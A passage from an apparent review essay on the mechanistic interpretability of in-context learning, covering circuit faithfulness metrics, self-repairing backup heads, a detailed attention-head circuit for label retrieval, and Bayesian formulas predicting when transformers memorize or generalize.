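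The drop of 19.5 per cent at 1 billion parameters does not necessarily conflict with the finding that induction heads hardly matter in larger models. Sabry and Belz also ablated induction heads that had high function-vector scores, and Yin and Steinhardt saw a drop too before they excluded such heads from the ablation.

### When the method changes the result

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports how much a circuit's score depends on the test. Its main example is the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. The original score of 87 per cent came from ablating whole heads at particular tokens by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit gave a median well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating heads at every token lowered the score, as did replacing outputs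 with values from another prompt instead of averages.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. A good average can also hide bad results on individual prompts, as the 89 per cent does here. On the real circuit, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

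Better measurement would not remove all of this variation, because different ablations can test different things. The same paper examines a tiny transformer whose workings are known because it was compiled from a known program. The transformer computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections supplies only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. Replacing its value with one from another input does no harm, because the positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Once the researchers settled that question and used a matching ablation, all three automatic search methods they tried found the correct circuit.

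Defenders of the standard can therefore reply that causal claims always compare what happened with some alternative, and that researchers only need to state which one. For the labelling prompt, replacing values with those from other labelling prompts would find the heads that determine whether the label is "foo" or "bar". Setting values to zero would also find heads that detect that a label comes next. Some results hold under several alternatives. Yin and Steinhardt reached the same conclusion when they repeated their main comparison with zeros and with the outputs of other randomly chosen heads.

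The choice of prompts is harder to deal with, because a circuit that explains one ordering of symbols well can be badly wrong about another, even though the task looks the same. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, a mix of Bs and Cs, and measured how the number of each affected the model's preference between two answers. When all the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed about 91 per cent of the effect. When all the Cs came first, ablating 12 heads removed only 66 per cent. The researchers then chose eight heads for each ordering and used patching to test each set on the other orderings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model alone, the scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

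Some circuits do carry over from symbols to written reports. Ablating eight heads that the researchers had chosen using symbols alone lowered the model's accuracy at comparing reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that one attention layer could compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout.

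Such self-repair can hide how much a head contributes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing how much a head adds to the logit of the correct token with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. The researchers ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text, and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

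Self-repair has more than one cause. In the names task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that some backup heads pay more attention to the right name once the name movers are gone. Other heads, which normally push that name's logit down, now do so less. Rushing and Nanda found a cause that needs no second copy of the mechanism. Before the output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever remains. This may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

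Where real backups exist, a complete explanation has to include them, but ordinary measurements may miss them. In the example with heads A and B, suppose B contributes nothing while A works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that measurements of single heads in an intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from a head that does nothing. Its method ablates the main heads first, then ranks each remaining head by how much its effect has grown. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time.

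The researchers next froze the eight top-ranked heads so that they could not respond to the loss of the name movers. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, below the published circuit's 0.30. The method also helped complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models. It beat a random choice of heads in all eight, but beat the more demanding alternative of adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

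This is the best available reply to the objection from self-repair, since it lets researchers search for hidden backups with modest resources, although they must already know the main heads. A single completeness score can also mislead. Gong and colleagues found that picking the heads with the largest effects after the ablation reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, but ablating those heads was much less similar to ablating the known backups.

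A full test of completeness would cover every subset of the circuit. That might be feasible for 26 heads, but the 189 heads that Gao and Gao list for Qwen3-4B-Base have more than 10⁵⁶ subsets. Researchers can show that a circuit this large is incomplete by finding one subset that fails, but any evidence that it is complete has to come from testing a sample of subsets.

The whole network is perfectly faithful and complete, so the standard also needs minimality. But minimality excludes only heads that never make much difference. If most heads matter a little under some ablation, a circuit that meets all three criteria could be nearly as large as the network.

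## A circuit for labelling sentences, tested for completeness

In November 2026, Gao and Gao published a circuit for prompts like the "foo" and "bar" example. It is the most detailed causal account so far of in-context learning in pretrained language models. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* had earlier proposed, in outline, that a model encodes each sentence and then merges the result with its label. Gao and Gao identify the attention heads for each step and what switches the lookup on. Most of their results come from Qwen3-4B-Base, with repeats in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

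### How the model reaches "bar"

An attention head uses two vectors from each earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token attracts, and the value is what the head copies. In this circuit, a label token's key and value hold different facts about its demonstration. Take a prompt with six compliments labelled "foo", six complaints labelled "bar" and a new complaint at the end:

1. In layers 10 to 23, about twenty writer heads copy the class of each sentence (compliment or complaint) to the label token after it. Later heads pick up this class through the label token's key, and the label itself through its value.
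2. At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write a code for the class of the query.
3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare this code with the keys. They attend more to the labels that followed complaints, and so copy "bar".
4. In the last six layers, copier heads and MLPs turn much of what the readers collected into a higher score for "bar".

Two other groups of heads regulate the lookup. One produces a gate signal that enables the lookup when labels repeat. The other, called the brakes, makes the model less likely to predict the label that appeared most recently.

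### Prompts that differ in one place

Gao and Gao score an answer by its margin, the natural log of the right label's probability minus the natural log of the wrong label's, measured in nats. At a margin of 0 the two labels are equally likely, and at 2 nats the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

Most of the evidence comes from pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into the other and measured how much of the difference in margin this reproduced. To find where the label is stored, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which moved Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. Copying the label tokens' keys and values at every layer reproduced this change exactly. Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, when the prompts differ only at those tokens,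 so the result doesn't show where Qwen stores the label. Copying only the values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of the change. For the eight sharpest readers, copying the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while copying the keys moved it by +0.56 nats.

To find where the class is stored, the researchers kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. This moved the margin by −2.87 nats. The keys now mattered, carrying −0.55 nats for the same eight readers, while the values carried +0.10. As a control, the researchers replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the circuit responds to the class of a sentence and hardly at all to its other details.

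The proof about label tokens also gives reason for caution about other studies. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that differed only in which label went with which class. They used a sentiment task and a six-way question task, and tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Contributions from the label tokens recovered 91 to 99 per cent of the demonstrations' effect. This agrees with Gao and Gao's circuit and suggests that label tokens also matter with six classes. But when two prompts differ only in their labels, the difference has to enter through the label tokens, so a high figure was likely before the test was run.

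Gao and Gao tested the heads at the final arrow by changing the query's class, which lowered the margin by 1.33 nats. The two heads that write the query's class accounted for 40 per cent of that change, while random pairs from the same layers accounted for almost none. Ablating twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers barely changed it. They chose these groups on one sample of prompts and tested them on another, which guards against picking heads that mattered only by chance.

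### The gate and the brakes

The model retrieves the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one demonstration per class, between 60 and 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. Gao and Gao attribute part of this improvement to repeated labels. They compared prompts whose four labels were, for example, "foo", "bar", "bar" and "foo" with otherwise identical prompts whose labels were "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz".

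Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads gather this information at the final arrow as a single direction in the residual stream. This gate direction mainly draws the reader heads' attention away from the first token of the prompt. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing to look up must still attend somewhere, and these heads use the first token. When no label repeated, one of the sharpest reader heads put 91 per cent of its attention there. The researchers ablated the detectors and added the gate direction by hand at its natural strength. That reader head's attention to the first token fell to 37 per cent, and the margin rose by 0.58 nats.

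The gate is the least understood part of the circuit. Ablating the sixteen detectors removes only about half of the signal's difference between the two kinds of prompt, and Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from. Removing the gate direction from the twenty readers' queries cancels only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer, so most of the effect goes through paths they have not identified. The gate also varies between models. When no label repeats, Llama still gives a label on 67 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 10 per cent.

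The evidence for the brakes is clearer. Ablating 24 of them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The readers attend more to recent demonstrations, and without the brakes the model tends to favour the last label. The brakes therefore make the model less confident on average but also less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations.

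### Keeping only the named heads

Gao and Gao tested whether the named heads are enough by keeping them and replacing the output of every other head at the final arrow. All earlier positions ran normally, so the label tokens already held the right classes and labels. The test therefore covers only how the model reads its stored demonstrations, and evidence for how it stores them must come from the paired prompts.

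Their first replacement values were averages over ordinary text. The margin then fell to between −0.79 and −0.88 nats whether they kept the named heads, an equal number of random heads or no heads. These averages were far from what the heads normally produce on labelling prompts, and inserting hundreds of them disrupted the later layers so badly that the test could not distinguish the circuit from random heads.

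They obtained usable results by taking replacement values from other prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. The table gives the resulting margins.

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All (the normal model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
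| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao put the result for the 79 heads at about 60 per cent of the margin, but the figures in the table give 49 per cent for the first pair of labels and 59 per cent for the second. The result was also sensitive to the choice of matching prompt. An early version of the test took its replacement values from the next prompt in the file, which had the same sentences with the other pair of labels. The 79 heads then appeared to outperform the full model by 0.49 nats on "foo" and "bar". After the researchers corrected the mistake, the heads fell short of the full model by 0.28 nats.

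When the researchers looked for heads that matter for meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", the list grew to 189. With all 189 heads, the margin was more than double that of the full model. Gao and Gao count this as success because it shows that no unlisted heads in the later layers are needed to produce the answer. Consistent with this, ablating the same 189 heads at the final arrow in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen hurt performance as much as ablating every head there.

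But the 189 heads are not faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense. On "foo" and "bar", the circuit misses the model's margin by 0.89 nats, while keeping no heads at all misses it by 0.69. The circuit overshoots because the unlisted late heads, on balance, also lower the margin. Those heads are therefore needed to explain how confident the model is, though not why it answers "bar". The match was better with meaningful labels, where the 189 heads came within 0.16 nats of the 2.87 that the demonstrations contribute in Qwen, although they overshot by 0.97 when the researchers used averages as replacement values.

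### Why so many heads

The circuit is far from minimal in the ordinary sense. Ablating any single head lowers Qwen's margin by at most 0.14 nats, and the head with that effect is one of the two that encode the query. Ablating any single reader lowers it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited strength of each head. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When the class of the query changes, 14 heads supply half of the direct change in the margin and 46 supply 80 per cent.

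This argument rules out a single responsible head, but it requires only seven, and the circuit has about ninety readers. If the circuit needed many readers only for strength, amplifying a few should make the others unnecessary. The researchers tried this with three of the top twenty. Ablating the other seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89 nats with rare labels and 0.50 with "foo" and "bar". Quadrupling the output of the three then reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44. The other readers must therefore carry information that these three lack. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work across so many readers.

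They also did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, so some of the 189 heads may turn out to be dispensable.

### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao also derived a formula for how much attention a reader pays to the labels that match the query:

m = na / (na + (N − n) + c)

Here N is the number of demonstrations and n is the number whose class matches the query's. Each non-matching label has a weight of 1, each matching label has a weight of a, and everything else in the prompt, including the first token, has a combined weight of c. The formula follows from how attention works. The empirical claim is that each head has its own a and c, which stay the same when the prompt changes.

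Suppose a head has a = 8 and c = 16. With one demonstration of each of two classes, it should give the matching labels 8/25 of its attention, or 32 per cent. The share should rise to 48/70, or 69 per cent, with six of each, and to 72/97, or 74 per cent, with nine of each.

The researchers fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations, divided among two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. Its median error in predicting attention was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama on prompts with one demonstration per class, which the researchers had not used for fitting.

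For prompts with 18 demonstrations, Gao and Gao set 0.07 as the highest median error that would count as success. The errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula predicted too much attention for more than nine heads in ten. Each head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which is divided among however many there are. One reader, for example, gave 18 per cent of its attention to six matching labels and 19 per cent to nine. They can describe this limit but not explain it, so the formula only summarises what the heads do at one prompt length.

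### Building the circuit and growing it

The researchers also set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand to carry out the proposed steps. The model looked up labels correctly, and its gate responded to interventions as expected. When they ablated its repeat detector, the margin fell from 0.83 to 0.39, and adding the gate signal back restored it to 0.84. This shows that the steps can work together, but not that training would produce them.

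They therefore trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on an artificial version of the task. These networks stored classes at the label tokens and looked them up with one or two readers in the last layer, but they did not form a gate. Gao and Gao reasoned, after the fact, that looking up a label had always improved predictions in the training data, so nothing in training favoured suppressing the lookup. To test this, they trained new networks on data in which the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of the five networks learned the task, and all four formed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they did not.

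This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because the explanation led to a new experiment that could have refuted it. Whether pretrained models have a gate for the same reason is less certain. Even in the small networks, steering along the gate direction opened the lookup in some and closed it in others, but did not fully do both in any one network.

Several other predictions failed:

- Gao and Gao expected that further training on long prompts, where a bias towards recent labels does more harm, would strengthen the brakes. Ablating the brakes had about the same effect after training on long prompts (1.32 nats) as after training on short ones (1.44). In both cases, the model came to depend about three times as much on its readers.
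- They expected that ablating the seven heads that add most directly to the answer would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, and the margin of error included zero.
- They expected to find at most ten further heads in the last eight layers that matter for meaningful labels, and found 37.
- They expected the combined effect of the brakes to grow steadily with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it grew up to 4 billion parameters and then fell slightly at 8 billion.

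The first failure concerns how the brakes develop in training, which the circuit does not describe. The others are mostly errors about how strong a group of heads is or how many heads it has. The account is better at identifying what a group does than at predicting these quantities.

### Retrieval or rule-fitting

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval. They found no step that resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent. They also argue that a model can only use classes it already represents. Classes based on parity, on the third letter of a word or on rules about digits never became usable, and the researchers could not read any of them from the residual stream at the arrow with a linear probe. When they wrote a class signal into the relevant label tokens and the query of parity prompts, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

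That experiment tests only the lookup, because the researchers did the classifying themselves. They acknowledge that the link between unrepresented classes and failure is correlational. The prompts also had far fewer demonstrations than de Wynter's models needed to perform best on unfamiliar tasks.

The task also favours retrieval. A model that already distinguishes complaints from compliments only has to match each category to its label, so it doesn't need to fit a rule. Chen and colleagues describe a similar ability as inducing a rule from the demonstrations, but their evidence fits a lookup equally well.

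Harder rules give a better test. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) described items by seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and labelled them by a hidden rule that used at most four of the attributes. They gave four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to determine the rule, and the models labelled new items with 67 to 83 per cent accuracy. When asked to state the rule, the models never listed exactly the right attributes, and the rules they stated were only 50 to 63 per cent accurate. One would expect this of models that compare new items with stored ones. But a network might also apply a rule internally that it cannot put into words, so the result does not establish retrieval.

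Other tasks cannot be solved by copying a label. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied patterns such as "cat dog cat" and "sun hat sun", after which "pen cup" should be followed by "pen", a word that does not occur in any of the demonstrations. In the circuit for this task, one group of heads represents tokens by their place in the pattern, a second continues the pattern and a third fetches the token for that place. In Gemma 2-2B, patching 16 heads from a prompt with ten demonstrations into one with none raised accuracy on this pattern from 1 to 56 per cent. Wessel concludes that the demonstrations amplify a procedure already present in the weights. This supports Gao and Gao's view that the model relies on what it learned in training, but the procedure is different.

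Numerical tasks also go beyond copying. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 examples of randomly generated functions. The models' errors were well below those expected from repeating the output of the nearest input, a strategy that *MachineLearningLM* (2025) lists among the surface cues that largely guide language models. But a weighted average of stored outputs could also beat that strategy, and it would still be a kind of lookup. Off-by-one addition, in which every sum is one too high, is a clearer case of going beyond copying. The right answer need not appear anywhere in the prompt, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) attributes models' success to a mechanism it calls function induction.

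Gao and Gao's circuit describes a learner, not just one learned function, because the same steps determine the new answers when the labels are swapped or when English and Spanish sentences replace the complaints and compliments. Their account also supplies much of what an explanation of a learner needs. The classes the model already represents act as its prior, the gate explains part of the learning curve, and the readers and brakes determine how the order of the demonstrations affects the answer.

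But it describes that learner only on one family of tasks, in which the model sorts short sentences into two classes with single-token labels, from at most twelve demonstrations. The researchers found readers, brakes and a gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and did not test larger ones. Wessel's circuit, which also appears in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, covers another family of tasks. An account of the whole learner would have to explain how one set of weights selects the right procedure for each prompt. The gate may be a small part of the answer, since it controls whether the model uses its stored labels.

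## Predicting behaviour on new prompts

Gao and Gao's attention formula matched prompts with 12 demonstrations but failed on prompts with 18. Supporters of the prediction standard think such failures matter most, because they hold that we understand a learner when we can predict what it will do with prompts and training conditions we have not tried.

One argument for this standard is that developers cannot test every prompt in advance, so an explanation that covers only tested prompts is of little use to them. Another is that new cases can distinguish between explanations that fit the old ones equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. A mechanism inside the model might respond to gender directly, or to professions as a stand-in for gender. Both explanations can fit the results when researchers repeat the original experiment,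 but they imply different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Predictions can go beyond the known cases in several ways. For the labelling prompt, they could cover:

- **New queries**, such as another complaint after the same demonstrations.
- **New tasks of the same kind**, such as sorting sentences about sport from sentences about cooking.
- **New prompt formats**, such as an instruction in unusual wording placed before the demonstrations.
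- **New training conditions**, such as the same network trained for longer or on fewer tasks.

Correctly predicting behaviour on new queries supports an explanation of the learned function. An explanation of the learner should also hold for new tasks and formats, and an explanation of why the network has that learner should hold for new training conditions.

### A formula for memorizing and generalizing

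Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, made the most precise predictions so far about new training conditions. They trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, drawn at random and then fixed, in three settings:

- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network sees a sequence of draws from one urn, with each ball put back afterwards, and predicts the next colour.
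- **Linear regression.** Each task is a weight vector, as in the earlier regression studies, with noise added to the outputs.
- **Classification.** Each sequence pairs items with one of two labels and ends with a noisy copy of one of the items. The network has to give its label.

In all three settings, after a short initial period, the network's output was close to the memorizing predictor, the generalizing predictor or a mixture of the two. (In the classification setting, the memorizing predictor recalls labels from training and ignores the rest of the prompt, so a network that matches it is not learning in context at all.) The researchers therefore modelled the network as a weighted average of the two ideal predictors, M and G:

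prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G

The weight w on memorizing depends on the amount of training and the number of tasks:

log(w / (1 − w)) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training sequences, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity.

The formula treats training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which grows with training. It grows more slowly than N because a network's loss falls more and more slowly, so each step adds less evidence than the one before. The second term represents a bias towards simple solutions, which other research has found in neural networks. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so it is usually the more complex of the two. To measure complexity, the researchers compressed the code and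 data for each predictor with four standard programs and took the smallest result in bits, C_M or C_G. The penalty is then

ΔC = log 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)

Anyone who knows the training tasks can calculate M, G, ΔL and the compressed sizes without examining the network. Only α, β and γ have to come from the network, and the researchers fitted these to its outputs without using its weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.05 and ΔC = 10, and that for some sequence M gives red a probability of 0.6 and G gives it 0.3.

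| Training steps | Evidence term | Log odds | Weight on M | Predicted probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.30 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.60 |

The researchers tested the formula in 72 variations of the three settings, changing the network width, sequence length and task size. Each variation included 11 training runs. They fitted the formula's three parameters on 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and task diversity and tested it on the rest. Across the variations, its predictions had a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 with the network in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. An earlier method fits a separate weight for every combination, so it would often have needed more than 900 numbers instead of three.

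The result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy in some respects. The held-back conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so most of them closely resembled conditions already in the data. The formula also excludes the first part of training, up to a cut-off that the researchers set by rule of thumb. In three of the classification variations, the formula failed to capture the network's tendency to memorize a small number of items. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. The change may be reasonable, since compressed Python code is a crude measure of complexity for a transformer, but they made it after seeing the results.

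### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) investigated how many training tasks a network needs before it can solve new ones. They trained an eight-layer transformer on a fixed set of weight vectors, with eight-number inputs and up to 16 demonstrations per prompt, and tested it on vectors from outside the set. In this setting, the predictor that generalizes is ridge regression.

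With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to outperform that predictor on new tasks. The researchers then lengthened training without adding tasks. The extra training moved the network's answers away from ridge regression for sets of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, and closer to it for sets of 32,768 or more. This network's task-diversity threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

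Like the Markov network, this one generalizes above the threshold even though memorizing would give a lower training loss. One possible reason is that the network cannot store so many tasks precisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred each stored task in the memorizing predictor by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this predictor, so imprecise storage alone does not explain its success.

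The threshold varied in fairly regular ways. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the input length, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. It was only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and it fell when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Someone who knows these trends can guess whether a similar network will handle new tasks, but the trends do not explain why there is a threshold.

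### Transient generalization

Generalization can also be temporary, as it was in some of the Markov networks. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used artificial data that a network could fit either by learning from the prompt or by recalling information from its weights. In-context learning appeared first, but recall gradually replaced it. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

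The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues offers one explanation for both phenomena. Early in training there is little evidence, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Evidence for memorizing then accumulates until it outweighs the penalty. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor takes more bits to store and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch comes later. If it comes after the end of training, the network seems to have passed a threshold. The switch occurs when the log odds are zero:

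N* = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

In the invented example, N* is 40,000 steps. Doubling the complexity penalty would raise it to 160,000.

The researchers drew three new predictions from this and tested them in the urn task. The weight on memorizing should trace an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), it should change fastest near the switch, and N* should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. All three held approximately. The last two switches they observed, after runs of up to 10 million steps, came later than the formula predicted. With a constant learning rate, the weight on memorizing also levelled off before reaching 1, whereas the formula implies it should keep rising. Lowering the learning rate over time brought some runs closer to the formula, but small changes to the training schedule could undo the improvement. The formula predicted the direction of each effect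 better than its size, and it was least accurate for the longest runs.

It also led to a dispute about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues say that further training there makes the network more like ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this false, but they measured the network's position relative to both ridge regression (G) and the memorizing predictor (M), on a scale where 0 means G and 1 means M, whereas Raventós and colleagues measured only its distance from G. Suppose M and G are a distance of 1 apart, and a network moves from 0.5 to 0.4 away from G and from 0.9 to 0.6 away from M. It has moved closer to G, but it has moved even more towards M, so its position on the relative scale has gone from 0.3 to 0.4.

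Both descriptions can be correct, but it is unclear whether the network would eventually switch to memorizing if training continued. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training of their smaller model, to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues emphasise regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, far below both of those thresholds, although their data were less noisy and the threshold may differ. Their formula implies that a network eventually switches whenever memorizing gives a lower loss, though the time this takes approaches infinity as the difference in loss approaches zero. Gibson and colleagues attributed the upper threshold in their Markov network to limited capacity, in which case no amount of training would produce the switch.

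Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings in which two predictors describe most of the behaviour. The Markov network needed four predictors, and they expect that extending the formula to all four would be straightforward. They also fitted and tested the formula mainly on sequences from the training tasks. M and G are defined for any sequence, so the formula can be used to predict the network's behaviour on a new task, but they leave testing this to future work.

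### Predictive laws for pretrained language models

For pretrained language models, whose training tasks nobody can list, researchers have taken the general form of Bayesian inference and fitted its unknown quantities to the models' behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used this approach to predict how performance improves with the number of demonstrations. In their simplest version, the model considers two possibilities, the demonstrated task and everything else. After n demonstrations, the probability of the right answer is

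(ρ₁p₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂p₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁p₁^(kn) + ρ₂p₂^(kn))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the two possibilities, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the right answer under each, and k measures how much the model learns from one demonstration. With ρ₁ = 0.1, ρ₂ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 1, the predicted probability of the right answer is 0.36 without demonstrations and rises to 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84 after one, two, three and four demonstrations.

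The researchers first tried the law on small transformers trained on artificial text like that of Xie and colleagues. They fitted it to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. Its average error was 4.9 per cent of the mean probability, compared with 6.2 per cent for a power law and 8.1 and 11.4 per cent for two other standard curves. The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five sources of text, as they should have been, because the sources had been sampled equally.

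When Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the whole curve, however, the Bayesian law did slightly worse than its rivals. They also fitted the whole curve for seven pretrained Gemma and Llama models, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. The evidence that the Bayesian law extrapolates better therefore comes from the artificial text. They conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but do not claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian. The law also describes an average over many prompts and treats all demonstrations as equally informative, so it cannot predict how a model will answer a particular query.

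Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, added a second influence on the model. Activation steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. They proposed that steering changes the model's prior, while demonstrations supply evidence, so that the two effects add:

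log odds of the behaviour = am + b + γn^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, n is the number of demonstrations, and the other four letters are constants fitted to the data. For example, if α = 0.5, γ = 1 and b = −6, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 36 demonstrations. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16.

One test used sentences from financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" each given a new meaning. The researchers gave the model up to 128 demonstrations at many steering strengths and predicted the results at strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.96. It was 0.87 when the model had to answer as someone with a trait the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

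These tests show that the formula works for new steering strengths. They give less evidence about longer prompts, because the fit already included every number of demonstrations at other strengths. The formula also has limits, since the model's answers were no better than chance under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in some models. Like the law for learning curves, the formula fits averages better than individual responses.

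### Unfamiliar instructions

The laws above keep the prompt's format fixed. Tong and colleagues consider what happens when the prompt includes an instruction that training never paired with the intended task. For instance, a speaker of Indian English may ask a model to "revert" to a message, meaning reply to it, but the model has mostly seen "revert" used to mean "undo".

In their theory, the outcome depends on whether the strange wording varies. Suppose each demonstration provides 1 nat of evidence for the right task and the instruction provides 5 nats for the wrong one. If the instruction appears once, or the prompt repeats it identically, the evidence for the wrong task stays at 5 nats, and six or more demonstrations outweigh it. If every demonstration has its own unfamiliar instruction, the evidence for the wrong task can grow with the number of demonstrations. If each instruction added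 1.2 nats, every further demonstration would shift the balance towards the wrong task.

This prediction is useful because an accuracy curve for one format would not reveal the change. However, training data do not determine how a model treats a pairing it has never seen, so Tong and colleagues assume a particular way of extending the ideal predictor to such prompts. Their bound for a real model includes an extra term for how far the model departs from that extension, and the prediction is reliable only if that term is small.

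### Predicting from attention patterns

All of these laws treat the model as a black box. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether looking inside helps. In their main experiment, which did not involve in-context learning, they trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid, using data that fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(()", which they kept out of the training data.

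Some networks had attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. The researchers identified these heads using only ordinary strings, on which the two rules agree. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

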